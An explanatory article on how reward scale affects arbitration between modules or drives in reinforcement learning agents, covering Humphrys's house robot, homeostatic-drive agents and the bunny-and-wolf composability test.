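# Reward Scale and Normalization in Agents with Several Drives

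## How several drives are combined into one action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent isn't told which action is right, so it tries different actions and gradually shifts towards those that lead to the most total reward over time.

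Most of the theory assumes a single reward, but many tasks do not come with one. A household robot has to clean, recharge itself and look out for smoke, and its designer may find it easier to write a separate reward for each job than one that covers them all. The designer can then train a separate learner on each reward and combine the learners' estimates to choose each action. Each learner, with its own reward and its own estimate of how good every action is for that reward, is called a module. When the reward stands for a need such as hunger, authors often call the module a "drive".

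The robot has only one body, so an arbitration rule must combine the modules' estimates into one action. Most arbitration rules compare numbers from different rewards, so the size of those numbers strongly affects the action, even if nobody considered it when writing the rewards.

### Rewards, discounting and Q-values

An agent that counted only the next reward would never cross an empty room to reach food. Reinforcement learning therefore counts later rewards too, at a reduced rate. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, a comparison of ways to combine modules in a simulated house robot, used the standard measure:

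R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1. Humphrys set it to 0.6, so a reward of 1 counted as 0.6 if it came one step late and as less than 0.01 if it came ten steps late. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps late would count as about 0.35. A module's horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps, roughly measures how far ahead its estimates reach. It is 2.5 steps at γ = 0.6 and ten steps at γ = 0.9. The horizon also affects how large a module's totals become, so the discount factor acts as a hidden weight.

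A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is a module's estimate of the discounted sum of future reward if the agent takes action a in state s now. In Q-learning, the method Humphrys used, the module starts with random estimates and corrects them after each action. It adds the reward just received to γ times the best Q-value available in the new state, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards this sum. The difference between the sum and the old estimate is the error. An agent with a single module only has to take the action with the highest Q-value.

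The action gap, the difference between one module's Q-values for two actions, is usually the quantity to watch when an agent has several modules. A module with Q-values of 7 and 6 has the same action gap, 1, as a module with Q-values of 1 and 0.

### Why split an agent at all

Splitting the task into modules keeps each learning problem small. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a bunny on a five-by-five grid that has to find food and avoid a wolf. A single learner that tracks the bunny, food and wolf faces 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 states, while a food module and a wolf module face 625 each. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* applies the idea to human behavior. Each module has its own states, reward and discount factor, and the modules share only the set of actions.

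A designer could still avoid arbitration by merging the rewards into one number before learning starts. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with keeping the rewards separate. The agent moved around a grid that held four resources and had to keep four internal levels near a set-point of 5. Each level fell a little at every step and rose when the agent stood where the matching resource was plentiful. One version of the agent had a single network, trained on one reward computed from all four levels. The other had four networks, each trained on the reward for its own level, and took the action with the highest Q-value summed across the networks.

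The modular version reached stable levels sooner than the single network and did well with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suspect that the modules make one another explore, since an action that suits one module takes the rest into unfamiliar states. Halfway through training, the researchers clamped one level at 20, a value that had not come up before. The modular agent held the other three levels steady, while the single network did not clearly recover.

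The environment was a toy world, and its four drives were nearly identical, with the same set-point, starting level and rate of depletion. This symmetry kept their rewards on a similar scale. The reward for each drive was the fall in its squared distance from the set-point, so a level that rose from 4.5 below to 3.5 below earned 20.25 − 12.25 = 8. If one drive had instead had a set-point of 50 and started 45 below it, the same one-unit rise would have earned 2,025 − 1,936 = 89, about eleven times as much. The total reward would then have favoured that drive because its gauge had a larger range.

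### Three arbitration rules and one example

A bunny at a fork can go left or right. Its food module has a Q-value of 2 for left and 1 for right, and its wolf module has 0 for left and 0.5 for right. Left is therefore better for food, and right is somewhat better for safety.

The sum rule adds the modules' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the largest total. For example, a bunny whose Q-values total 2 for left and 1.5 for right goes left. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) bases its agent design on this rule.

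The highest-value rule executes the action with the largest Q-value in any single module. The food module's largest Q-value is 2 and the wolf module's is 0.5, so the bunny goes left again.

The greatest-loss rule executes the preferred action of the module with the largest loss, where a module's loss is its Q-value for its own preferred action minus its Q-value for the action that would otherwise win. The food module would lose 2 − 1 = 1 if the agent went right, and the wolf module would lose 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 if the agent went left, so the agent again goes left. Humphrys calls the learned version of this rule W-learning.

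Now change only the wolf module's numbers, once by multiplying them by 10 and once by adding 100 to the originals:

| Wolf module's values (left, right) | Sum | Highest value | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0, 0.5 | left (2 against 1.5) | left (2 against 0.5) | left (1 against 0.5) |
| Times 10: 0, 5 | right (6 against 2) | right (5 against 2) | right (5 against 1) |
| Plus 100: 100, 100.5 | left (102 against 101.5) | right (100.5 against 2) | left (1 against 0.5) |

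The wolf module ranks right highest in every row, so the bunny would behave the same way in all three cases if that module alone controlled it. When the modules are combined, the bunny's behavior differs across the cases.

If the wolf module's values Q are replaced by cQ + k, where c is a positive multiplier and k is a constant, the sum rule adds k to the totals for both left and right, so k does not affect the choice. Under the greatest-loss rule, k cancels in the subtraction. Both rules therefore depend only on the gaps between action values. Because c stretches those gaps, it can change the decision, and in this example the decision flips under both rules once c passes 2. The highest-value rule compares the values themselves, so it depends on both c and k. With k at zero, its decision flips at c = 4. Multiplying every module's values by the same positive factor changes nothing under any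 of the three rules, so scale matters only through the ratio between modules.

Adding 100 may look like an artificial thing to do, but it can happen by accident. If a designer gives a module a bonus of 1 for every step, in a task that never ends and with γ = 0.99, the bonus adds exactly 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 to all of that module's Q-values. (Where the task can end, such a bonus is no longer a pure shift, since it rewards the agent for making the task last.)

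Apart from scale, the rules also reflect different ideas of a fair outcome. Humphrys gives a case with two actions in which one module has values of 1.1 and 1 and the other has 0 and 0.9. The highest-value rule takes the first action, for a combined value of 1.1. The greatest-loss rule takes the second, for 1.9, because the second module would lose 0.9 under the first action, while the first module would lose only 0.1 under the second. The sum rule makes the same choice, as it always does with two modules and two actions, but the two rules can differ when there are more modules. Suppose there are three wolves near the fork, each with its own copy of the original wolf module. Going right then totals 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 against 2 for left, so the sum rule switches to right. The greatest-loss rule still compares 1 with 0.5 and stays with left. Under the sum rule, adding copies of a module therefore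 has the same effect as multiplying its values. This matters in practice because *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* sums over every nearby object as well as over every kind of module.

### Why no fact settles the scale

The modules themselves do not determine which multiplier is correct. The reason goes back to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. If an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy four consistency axioms, there is a numerical scale, called a utility function, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit are both valid temperature scales, though they differ in the size of a degree and the location of zero.

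A module's preferences between gambles determine the ratios between its own reward differences, but not the size of those differences relative to another module's. For example, a module that assigns 0, 0.5 and 2 to three outcomes is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 25 percent chance of the best outcome and a 75 percent chance of the worst. Multiplying the values by 10 and adding 100 gives 100, 105 and 120, and the module is still indifferent at 25 percent. Each module ranks gambles by its own reward, so its rankings give no information about another module's units.

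Humphrys observed that a module receiving a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise learns the same behavior if any other positive number replaces the 1. With three or more reward levels, the relative differences between them matter, but multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number still doesn't change the learned behavior.

The sum rule is the natural choice when the designer starts with one overall reward and splits it into parts, because the parts then share a common unit. Russell and Zimdars show that it even yields the best possible policy for the whole agent, provided that each module learns by Sarsa, a method that estimates an action's value from what the whole agent actually does afterward. Plain Q-learning makes the combined behavior worse because it assumes that each module will get its preferred action at every later step. In these cases, however, the common unit comes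 from the designer's overall reward, which already sets how much food matters relative to avoiding wolves.

Designers have to get the common unit from outside the modules. Humphrys used a genetic search to tune the reward strengths against an overall score. Dulberg and colleagues made their drives alike. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, use a rule similar to the greatest-loss rule. Modules bid for control of the agent, and the highest bidder acts for a fixed number of steps. A module's control gain is its expected reward if it wins the auction minus its lowest possible expected reward if it loses. The auction penalizes modules in proportion to their bids so that overbidding does not benefit them. Shabadi and Mallik prove that the module with the largest control gain wins under certain conditions on the size of the penalty and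 the margin between modules.

The charge does not remove the scale problem, however. Each module is charged in units of its own reward, so a module with rewards ten times as large has ten times as much to gain from control but is charged the same amount for a given bid. Shabadi and Mallik avoid this problem because all their objectives come from one family and the modules can be copies of a single policy. Simpkins and Isbell instead aim to support modules written by different programmers who never agree on units. They list scale invariance among the properties an arbitration rule should have, and none of the three rules has it.

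### Two routes by which scale acts

Reward scale affects an agent's behavior both when a rule compares the modules' values to choose an action and during learning, when errors change parameters that several rewards share.

The fork shows the first route. The second arises when one network is trained on several rewards, typically with a separate output, or value head, for each, and it requires no comparison between actions. Every error adjusts the shared part of the network, and larger errors adjust it more. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) works out how much more for ordinary gradient descent on a squared error. If a shared parameter θ is multiplied by an output weight w to predict a target y, the correction to θ is proportional to w × (y − wθ). When the targets grow tenfold, the error grows tenfold, and once the network has adapted,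 w is about ten times larger too, so the correction to θ is about a hundred times larger. In the paper's summary, every doubling of the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers "for no clear reason".

Suppose both output weights start at 1, the food head's error pulls the shared parameter θ up by 1, and the wolf head's error pulls it down by 0.5. θ then moves up. If the wolf rewards are multiplied by 10 and the wolf head's output weight adapts, that weight becomes 10 and the error becomes 5, so the downward pull is 10 × 5 = 50. θ is now fitted almost entirely to the wolf estimate, and the food module's Q-values may be poor, whatever rule later combines them.

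Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, describe the same effect in an agent that learns many video games with one network. The agent plays each game separately, so the games never compete for an action, but games with larger returns still cause larger updates to the network. Returns grow with the size of individual rewards, and also when rewards come more often or the agent gets better at the game.

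How much difference in scale an agent can tolerate is less clear. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the warning that large rewards can dominate a shared value estimate, but report no added instability in their own experiments. They trained control agents on many variants of a reward at once, but the variants they generated scaled each component by a factor between a quarter and four, and two of their three base algorithms already normalized rewards. A larger mismatch occurs in *Two is better than one* (2026), which trains a language model on two rewards, one confined to the range from 0 to 1 and the other with a range that depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. When the two were combined before normalizing, the second reward's share of the gradient was roughly ten times the first's.

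Reward scale can affect both learning and the choice of action, and a remedy for one effect may not fix the other. Dulberg and colleagues gave each drive its own network, so scale could affect only the choice of action, whereas in the video-game agent it could affect only learning. Scale can affect both in an agent that shares one network among several value heads and sums their outputs. Van Hasselt and colleagues' method evens out the updates but deliberately keeps the value estimates in their original units. If such an agent used this method and added the estimates together, a wolf module with tenfold rewards would still outweigh the food module at the fork.

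## A house robot whose drives are as strong as their rewards

If modules can only be compared using a unit from outside them, a designer can supply that unit by choosing the size of each module's reward. Mark Humphrys did this in his doctoral work at the University of Cambridge in 1996 and 1997. His agent was an imaginary household robot that serves as security camera, smoke alarm and vacuum cleaner. He made one of its drives stronger than another by adjusting the size of their rewards.

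### The house and the modules

The robot lives on a 15-by-15 grid with a wall around the edge, three entrances and two inner walls. The layout changes at random every 700 steps. People cross from one entrance to another and drop a piece of dirt every three steps, until five pieces lie on the floor. At each step there is a 1 in 70 chance that a fire starts, and an existing fire spreads by one square every ten steps. The robot puts a fire out by moving onto it. It can carry ten pieces of dirt before it has to return to its plug and empty the bag. It should follow strangers and keep out of the family's way, but it has to go right up to a person to tell which they are.

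The robot can move in eight directions or stay still. In Humphrys's setup, it senses the direction of the plug and of the nearest dirt, wall, person and smoke, but not their distances. It also senses whether the bag is full, whether the person is family or a stranger, and whether a wall stands between it and the smoke. This gives about 1.2 million possible states and, with nine actions, 10.8 million state-action pairs.

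Humphrys scored every version of the robot on one overall reward, which he calls the global reward. The robot gains 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and 0.1 for arriving at the plug. It loses 1 point for getting in the family's way. It also loses 0.1 for each step on which a stranger is in the house unseen, 0.1 for each step on which a fire burns, and a further 0.5 if the fire is large. These rewards make putting out one fire worth as much as picking up five pieces of dirt. Such lists are hard to write, and under an earlier one that Humphrys tried, the best strategy was to jump in and out of the plug without stopping.

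A single Q-learner trained on the global reward averaged 6.285 points per 100 steps. Humphrys's best hand-written program, which dealt with fire first, then people, then a full bag and then dirt, averaged 8.612. He then tried a design by Long-Ji Lin in which several modules each suggest an action and a switch, itself a Q-learner, chooses which action to take. Four modules learned to seek dirt, the plug, strangers and fires respectively, and a fifth learned to avoid family, each from a private reward of 1 or 0. The switch learned from the global reward, and the robot scored 13.641.

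In Lin's design the size of a private reward has no effect, because each module passes the switch only an action. Humphrys noticed that the switch was learning facts already contained in the modules' Q-values, for instance that the dirt module has much to gain when dirt is in view. He therefore replaced the switch with a gate that lets through the action with the highest bid, and gave the modules ways to compute their bids from their Q-values. He also added three modules. One earns a reward when the robot loses sight of the wall, so it steers the robot toward open space. Another earns a reward when the nearest wall lies in the same direction as a step earlier, which he meant to encourage wall following. The third earns a reward when the robot identifies a person.

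### From reward size to strength

In W-learning, the learned version of the greatest-loss rule, a module's bid, W, is its loss as estimated from experience. Whenever the robot executes another module's action, the module estimates its loss as the Q-value of the action it had suggested minus the sum of its own reward and γ times its best Q-value in the new state. It then moves W part of the way towards the result. The module in control does not update its bid. Its expected loss is zero, so updates would lower the bid until the module lost control, and the contest would never settle.

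The effect of reward size is easiest to see in a module with two reward levels, r when a good event happens and s when it does not, with r larger than s. Let g be the discounted count of good events that follow an action: a good event now counts 1, one a step later counts γ, and so on. At Humphrys's γ of 0.6 the weights of all steps together add up to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so the steps without a good event have a combined weight of 2.5 − g. The Q-value of the action is then

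Q = g·r + (2.5 − g)·s = 2.5s + g·(r − s)

The term 2.5s is the same for every action, so the gap between two actions with counts g₁ and g₂ is (g₁ − g₂)·(r − s). The counts determine which action is better, and r − s only scales the gap. Humphrys states in *W-learning with subspaces (test in House Robot)*, a chapter of his thesis, that the bid is therefore proportional to r − s and doesn't depend on the two rewards in any other way.

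Suppose that the dirt module can pick up a piece of dirt now, or one step later if another module's action is chosen, and that no more dirt follows. The counts are 1 and 0.6, so the loss is 0.4 × (r − s). With r = 8 and s = 5, the module bids 1.2. With r = 2 and s = 0 it bids 0.8, and with r = 10 and s = 9 it bids only 0.4, although those rewards are the largest. The three versions suggest the same actions, but the robot's chances of carrying them out are very different.

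The highest-value rule ranks the modules differently because it compares Q-values directly, so 2.5s does not cancel. For the action that picks up the dirt now, the rewards 10 and 9 give a Q-value of 23.5, the rewards 8 and 5 give 15.5, and the rewards 2 and 0 give 2. The module with the smallest gap between its rewards therefore has the highest bid. Humphrys avoided the problem by fixing s at 0, which left one number per module to adjust.

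When a module has three or more reward levels, raising one reward while the others stay fixed can change which action the module ranks highest, as Humphrys shows in *3-reward (or more) reward functions*. Suppose one action earns a middling reward on each of the next four steps, another earns only the top reward on the fifth step, and all other rewards are 0. At γ = 0.6, the weights on the four middling rewards total 2.176, and the weight on the fifth step is about 0.13. The module therefore switches to the second action once the top reward is about 17 times the middling one. Its bids may then rise or fall, since its top-ranked action may now match that of a module it used to conflict with.

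Multiplying all of a module's rewards by the same positive number c is still safe, because it multiplies every Q-value by c too. Humphrys compares this to changing the unit of measurement.

The bids also become c times as large if the same module stays in control, but control often changes. A module with a larger bid may take over a state and cause a third module a heavy loss. The third module's bid then rises until it takes over, and the original module faces a different loss than before. Humphrys therefore could not just multiply the final bids by c and had to run the whole competition again.

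A badly chosen reward can let one module control the robot almost all the time. Humphrys describes a robot whose wall module has a large reward while every other module has 0.001. With rewards of r and 0 and a discount factor of 0.6, a module's Q-values lie between 0 and 2.5r, so none of the others can bid more than 0.0025. Suppose the wall module's reward is 1, the top of the range Humphrys used. It then bids more than 0.0025 even when it stands to lose only one reward eleven steps away, since 0.6¹¹ is about 0.0036, and it wins nearly everywhere. Its reward depends on the nearest wall staying in the same direction, so its preferred action is to stay still, and the robot spends all its time standing with a wall in sight.

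### Searching for the right sizes

Humphrys used a genetic algorithm to choose the eight rewards. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them and breeds new candidates from the better ones. Here each candidate was a set of eight rewards, and a population of 60, random at the start, evolved for 30 generations. Humphrys trained each module once with a reward of 1 and used the multiplication rule to get its Q-values for any other reward, so only the bidding had to be run again for each candidate.

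He repeated the search for each way of bidding. These are the best rewards it found for three of them:

| Module | Earns its reward when the robot | Greatest loss, learned bids | Highest value | Greatest loss, computed bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | picks up dirt | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Plug | arrives at the plug | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Open space | loses sight of the wall | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
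| Wall | has the nearest wall in the same direction as before | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Identification | identifies a person | 0.54 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Stranger | has a stranger in view | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Family | is not in the family's way | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Fire | puts out a fire | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

A fire is worth five times as much as a piece of dirt in the global reward, but the dirt module has the larger private reward in two of the three columns. Private and global rewards differ because a module's private reward has to make its bid high enough to win the states in which its action matters. How high that is depends on what the other modules do. With learned bids, the plug module's reward of 0.01 is too small for it to win control at all. Humphrys found that the robot still reached the plug often enough, because the open-space module kept taking it through the middle of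 the house. The identification module has a much larger reward, 0.54, but it also hardly ever took control, since the stranger module approaches unidentified people anyway.

The family module's reward is 0.67 in one column and 0.08 in the next. Humphrys does not comment on this, but the formula above suggests a reason. The module collects its reward whenever the robot is not in the family's way, which is nearly every step. Under the highest-value rule, a reward of 0.67 would give it a Q-value of about 1.7 even in an empty room, enough to outbid most modules that had something to do. At 0.08, its Q-values cannot exceed 0.2. Under the greatest-loss rule, this steady reward drops out of the bid, so the module can have a large reward without controlling the robot in empty rooms.

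The scores per 100 steps were as follows:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Single Q-learner on the global reward | 6.285 |
| Hand-written order of priorities | 8.612 |
| Greatest loss, bids learned from each module's own senses | 13.446 |
| Switch trained on the global reward | 13.641 |
| Greatest loss, bids learned from the full state | 14.871 |
| Highest value | 15.313 |
| Greatest loss, bids computed directly from Q-values | 18.212 |

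Tuned reward sizes thus did about as well as a trained switch and took far less memory. The switch design stored 9.6 million values, while W-learning with bids learned from each module's own senses stored 1,600. The table is weaker evidence on which bidding rule is best. The greatest-loss rule appears three times, with scores from 13.4 to 18.2, so the accuracy of the bids seems to have mattered at least as much as the rule.

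A module that bids from its own senses alone has to make the same bid in many different situations. The fire module, for example, cannot tell whether there is also dirt nearby, so its bid averages over both cases. Humphrys also suspected that the greatest-loss rule had little advantage in this house. The rule does better when one module can make a small detour that another badly needs, but here a small detour usually means moving in a neighboring direction, and neighboring directions have similar values for most modules.

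The search was coarse, as Humphrys says. The reported rewards all fall on 16 evenly spaced levels between 0.01 and 1.00, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations for eight modules. A search with 30 generations of 60 candidates can score at most 1,800 of them. Better settings may well exist for every row. All the results also come from one simulated house.

### The global reward behind the search

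The modules learned and bid without access to the global reward, but the search used it to score each candidate, and this scoring set the exchange rate. If a fire had been worth 0.5 points on Humphrys's list instead of 5, the same search on the same modules would presumably have settled on different private rewards, and the robot would have let more fires burn.

Humphrys argues that nobody has to write the overall score down. Natural evolution scores animals by whether they survive. A designer who knows good behavior on sight can also tune the rewards by hand. If a module never wins control, the designer raises its reward little by little until it wins in the one or two states where it needs to, and stops well before it takes over the robot. He calls the result "effectively an adjustable global reward function", and this seems right. The designer doesn't have to state an exchange rate between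 drives in numbers, but the environment or the designer's judgment still has to provide one, and the robot will be only as good as that judgment.

### Why he did not standardize the bids

It would be less work to put the modules on a common scale automatically. One method Humphrys considered uses a z-score as each module's bid. The z-score is the difference between the Q-value of the module's preferred action and the mean of its Q-values for all actions in that state, divided by the standard deviation of those Q-values. Multiplying the module's rewards by c multiplies both the difference and the standard deviation by c, so the bid stays the same. A variant suited to learned bids divides the module's loss by the standard deviation, and c cancels there too.

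Humphrys rejected z-scores because he needed unequal modules. A house robot should have some strong drives and some weak ones, and with z-scores the designer can no longer change their strength by changing the rewards. The modules still aren't equal, and he writes that scaling "makes their inequalities fixed".

Two invented modules with nine actions each illustrate his point. The first has a Q-value of 1 for one action and 0 for the other eight, as a dirt-collecting module might when only one action leads to dirt. The second has a Q-value of 1 for eight actions and 0 for the ninth, as a collision-avoidance module might when only one action leads to a collision. Both sets of Q-values have a standard deviation of 0.314. The first module bids (1 − 1/9)/0.314, or about 2.83, and the second bids (1 − 8/9)/0.314, or about 0.35. The dirt module's bid is eight times as large, and making the reward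 for avoiding collisions ten or a thousand times larger would not change either bid.

The z-score also fails when there are only two actions. The better action is always exactly one standard deviation above the mean, so a module makes the same bid whether it stands to lose a lot of reward or a little.

Range or variance normalization can still be suitable when every drive is meant to have equal influence. An impossibility result limits what any arbitration rule can achieve if it ignores units altogether. Humphrys did not want equal influence, and he accepted that all the Q-values had to be on one scale because he was going to adjust the rewards against one another anyway.

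### Strengths that follow need

The genetic search permanently fixed each module's strength. Bids still varied with what the robot sensed, so the fire module bid more when the robot saw a fire with no wall in the way. But the robot cannot sense its battery level, and the plug module's only input is the direction of the plug. That module's reward is the same whether the battery is full or empty, whereas food is more rewarding to an animal when it is hungry.

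Dulberg and colleagues build this into the reward, which for each drive is the fall in its squared distance from its set-point. Call the distance d and suppose that the agent raises the level by a small amount u. The reward is

d² − (d − u)² = 2du − u²

For small u, this reward is roughly proportional to d. A gain of 0.1 earns 0.89 when the level is 4.5 below its set-point and 0.19 when it is 1 below. The same amount of resource therefore earns the most reward for the most deprived drive, and under the sum rule that drive's larger action gaps carry more weight in the choice, without anyone retuning the strengths while the agent runs. Once the level has reached the set-point, a further gain earns a small negative reward. The penalty for neglecting a drive also grows as the neglect continues. Each level falls by 0.004 per step, which brings a penalty of about 0.008 at a distance of 1 and 0.036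 at a distance of 4.5.

The researchers still had to choose how steeply strength rises with need. In their general formula, the drive is the mth root of the distance raised to the power n, and they set n to 4 and m to 2, which gives the square of the distance. If they had set both to 2, the drive would have been the distance itself. A gain of 0.1 would have earned 0.1 whether the agent was starving or nearly full, and the strengths would have been as fixed as Humphrys's. If they had set n to 6 and kept m at 2, the same gain would have earned 5.94 at a distance of 4.5 and 0.27 at a distance of 1, making the needier drive about 22 times as strong instead of about five.

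The other constants also matter, although they were the same for all four drives. A drive that depleted twice as fast as the rest would be deprived more often and so would steer the agent more often. The sum rule gives each drive a weight of 1. Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor, 0.5, by trying a range of values on the agent with a single network and keeping the best, then used the same value for the modular agent.

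The root in the formula also affects the comparison between those two agents. The single network's reward is based on the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all four distances. With one drive this equals the squared distance, but with several it doesn't equal the sum of the squares. Suppose one level is 4 below its set-point, another is 1 below, and the other two are exactly right. In the modular agent, moving a level 0.1 closer to its set-point earns 0.79 for the needier drive and 0.19 for the milder one. In the single network, the same changes earn 0.79 and 0.01. The single network therefore had very little reason to attend to a mild need while a severe one lasted, and the two agents were pursuing different goals.

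This may also partly explain what happened when the researchers clamped one level at 20. The clamped level is 15 above its set-point, and the fourth power of 15 is 50,625, far larger than the other terms under the root. If the other three levels are each 1 below their set-points, a gain of 0.1 in one of them earned the single network about 0.10 with the fourth level at its set-point and less than 0.001 after the clamp. In the modular agent it earned 0.19 in both cases. Dulberg and colleagues treat the single network's failure to recover as evidence that modules are robust. But while all the networks in both agents received the odd reading of 20 as an input, only the single network also had its remaining rewards cut more than a hundredfold. Running the single network on the plain sum of the squared distances would show how much of the failure came from the root.

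The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), suggests that the principles behind the argument for modules may also explain why people have long described humans as made up of "multiple selves".

An agent can also apply its needs when it chooses an action, instead of building them into the reward. In *Reward bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues model an animal that learns separate values for food, water and so on, and weights each set by its current need. When the animal becomes thirsty, the water values immediately count for more, without any relearning. This resembles Humphrys's trick of learning Q-values for a reward of 1 and multiplying them afterwards, except that the multiplier changes with the animal's state. To test the model, Millidge and colleagues looked for dopamine neurons that encode errors for some kinds of reward more than for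 others, but they had only a small dataset from one primate.

Someone still has to choose how large a multiplier each level of thirst produces. Kompella, Kazerounian and Schmidhuber (2014) describe an agent that learns part of this relationship in *An Anti-Hebbian Learning Rule to Represent Drive Motivations for Reinforcement Learning*. Their system models the agent's internal drive state with minor component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary least. It then scales each stimulus by how strongly that stimulus satisfies the currently active drive.

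In *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, Konidaris and Barto (2006) separate the scale of a robot's drives from their priority, which Humphrys had combined in a single number. Their framework keeps the levels of all the drives comparable, while a separate mechanism adapts each drive's priority during the robot's lifetime. The resulting rewards work with existing methods for balancing several reward functions. This avoids Humphrys's objection to standardized bids, because a drive on a common scale can still become stronger or weaker through its priority. But the designer must still decide what should raise a priority and how fast. If the priority of recharging rises too slowly, the robot's battery will run out before it reaches the plug.

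## A bunny agent with one module's rewards multiplied by ten

Humphrys could tune his eight reward sizes against one another because he had written all eight modules for one house. A programmer who borrows someone else's module has no reason to expect its rewards to be on the same scale as those of the other modules. Simpkins and Isbell wanted modules that other programmers could reuse unchanged, which they call composable, for a programming language with reinforcement learning built in. The earlier applications they reviewed had each come from a single team, whose modules had comparable rewards from the start. Simpkins and Isbell tested what happens when the rewards are not comparable.

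### The tenfold test

The agent is the bunny, which moves one square at a time north, south, east or west on a five-by-five grid. When it eats, new food appears elsewhere. When the wolf catches it, the bunny reappears elsewhere, so the task never ends. The food module's reward is 1 for a meal and −0.1 for each step without one. The wolf module's reward is −1 when the wolf catches the bunny and 0.1 for each step when it doesn't. The discount factor is 0.9.

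Simpkins and Isbell compared two ways of combining the modules. GM-Sarsa ("greatest mass" Sarsa) applies the sum rule to modules that learn by Sarsa, and Arbi-Q, their own method, uses a learned arbitrator. They trained each agent with the rewards above and again with the wolf module's rewards multiplied by 10, as if a programmer had swapped in another author's wolf module. At regular points in training, they paused learning and measured the agent's average score per step, where a step scores 1 if the bunny eats, 0 if the wolf catches it and 0.5 otherwise.

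The summing agent settled at a lower score with the multiplied rewards than with matching rewards. Arbi-Q reached scores similar to those of the summing agent with matching rewards, and the multiplication did not affect it. Simpkins and Isbell show these results as learning curves without numerical final scores, so it is hard to say exactly how much the summing agent's score fell.

### How the sum goes wrong

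Simpkins (2017) works through a single decision in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, the dissertation on which the paper is based. The bunny, the wolf and the food stand in a row from left to right, so moving right takes the bunny towards the food and into the wolf. This example gives the wolf module 0.5 for a safe step and multiplies the food module's rewards instead of the wolf module's.

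If the bunny goes right, the food module expects −0.1 now and a meal on the next step, so its Q-value is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. If the bunny goes left, the meal comes later, and the Q-value is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62. (The dissertation prints 0.72, a slip that does not affect the outcome.) The other values follow in the same way:

| | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Food module | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Wolf module | −0.4 | 0.95 |
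| Sum | 0.4 | 1.57 |
| Food module, rewards times 10 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Sum with the multiplied food module | 7.6 | 7.15 |

With the original rewards the bunny goes left and survives, but when the food module's rewards are multiplied by ten, it goes right and the wolf eats it. The food module's action gap is 0.18 and the wolf module's is 1.35, so the decision flips once the multiplier passes 1.35/0.18 = 7.5.

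In the actual experiment the error goes the other way, and the bunny becomes too cautious. Suppose it can eat now or one step later, and eating now carries an extra risk of being caught. Counting only that meal, waiting lowers the food module's return by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Being caught lowers the wolf module's reward by 1.1 compared with a safe step. The summing agent therefore accepts an extra risk of up to about 18 percent. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten raises the loss from being caught to 11, and the agent then refuses any extra risk above about 1.8 percent.

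### An arbitrator with its own reward

Arbi-Q's arbitrator is a reinforcement learner whose possible actions are the modules. It learns which module to put in control in each state, and that module then takes its preferred action. The arbitrator learns from a separate reward, which Simpkins and Isbell named LiveLongProsper, while each module learns from its own reward.

In the row example, putting the food module in control earns the arbitrator 0.5 for a safe step and then 0 when the wolf catches the bunny, for a value of 0.5. Putting the wolf module in control earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the arbitrator chooses the wolf module. Multiplying either module's rewards doesn't change these values, because the arbitrator doesn't use the modules' Q-values and a module's preferred action is the same at any scale. For the same reason, Arbi-Q works equally well when the modules use Q-learning,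 which produces overoptimistic values that distort the result when they are summed across modules.

The design is similar to the switch that Humphrys tried in his house robot, and it has the same memory requirement. The arbitrator has to learn about all 15,625 states of the full task unless the designer simplifies what it observes. With two modules to choose from, it needs 31,250 entries, in addition to 5,000 for the modules. A summing agent stores only the 5,000, and a single learner with four actions stores 62,500.

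Arbi-Q also cannot choose a compromise action. Suppose the food module values three moves at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the wolf module values them at 0, 0.9 and 1. The sum rule takes the second move, which is nearly ideal for both modules, but Arbi-Q can only take the first or the third. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge the general problem that the best action in a state may not be any module's first choice.

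### Five conditions that no rule can meet together

It might seem simpler to look for a better formula, one that combines any set of Q-values sensibly whatever their scales. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, showed that such a formula can't have every property a designer would want. They treated the modules as a small society and the choice of action as a vote, which let them use a theorem about combining individual preferences that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Simpkins and Isbell list five conditions:

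- Universality: the rule works for any set of modules, whatever Q-values they have.
- Unanimity: if every module prefers the same action, the agent takes it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the choice between left and right depends only on how the modules value left and right. Their values for going forward make no difference to it.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one module's Q-values by a positive number does not change the action.
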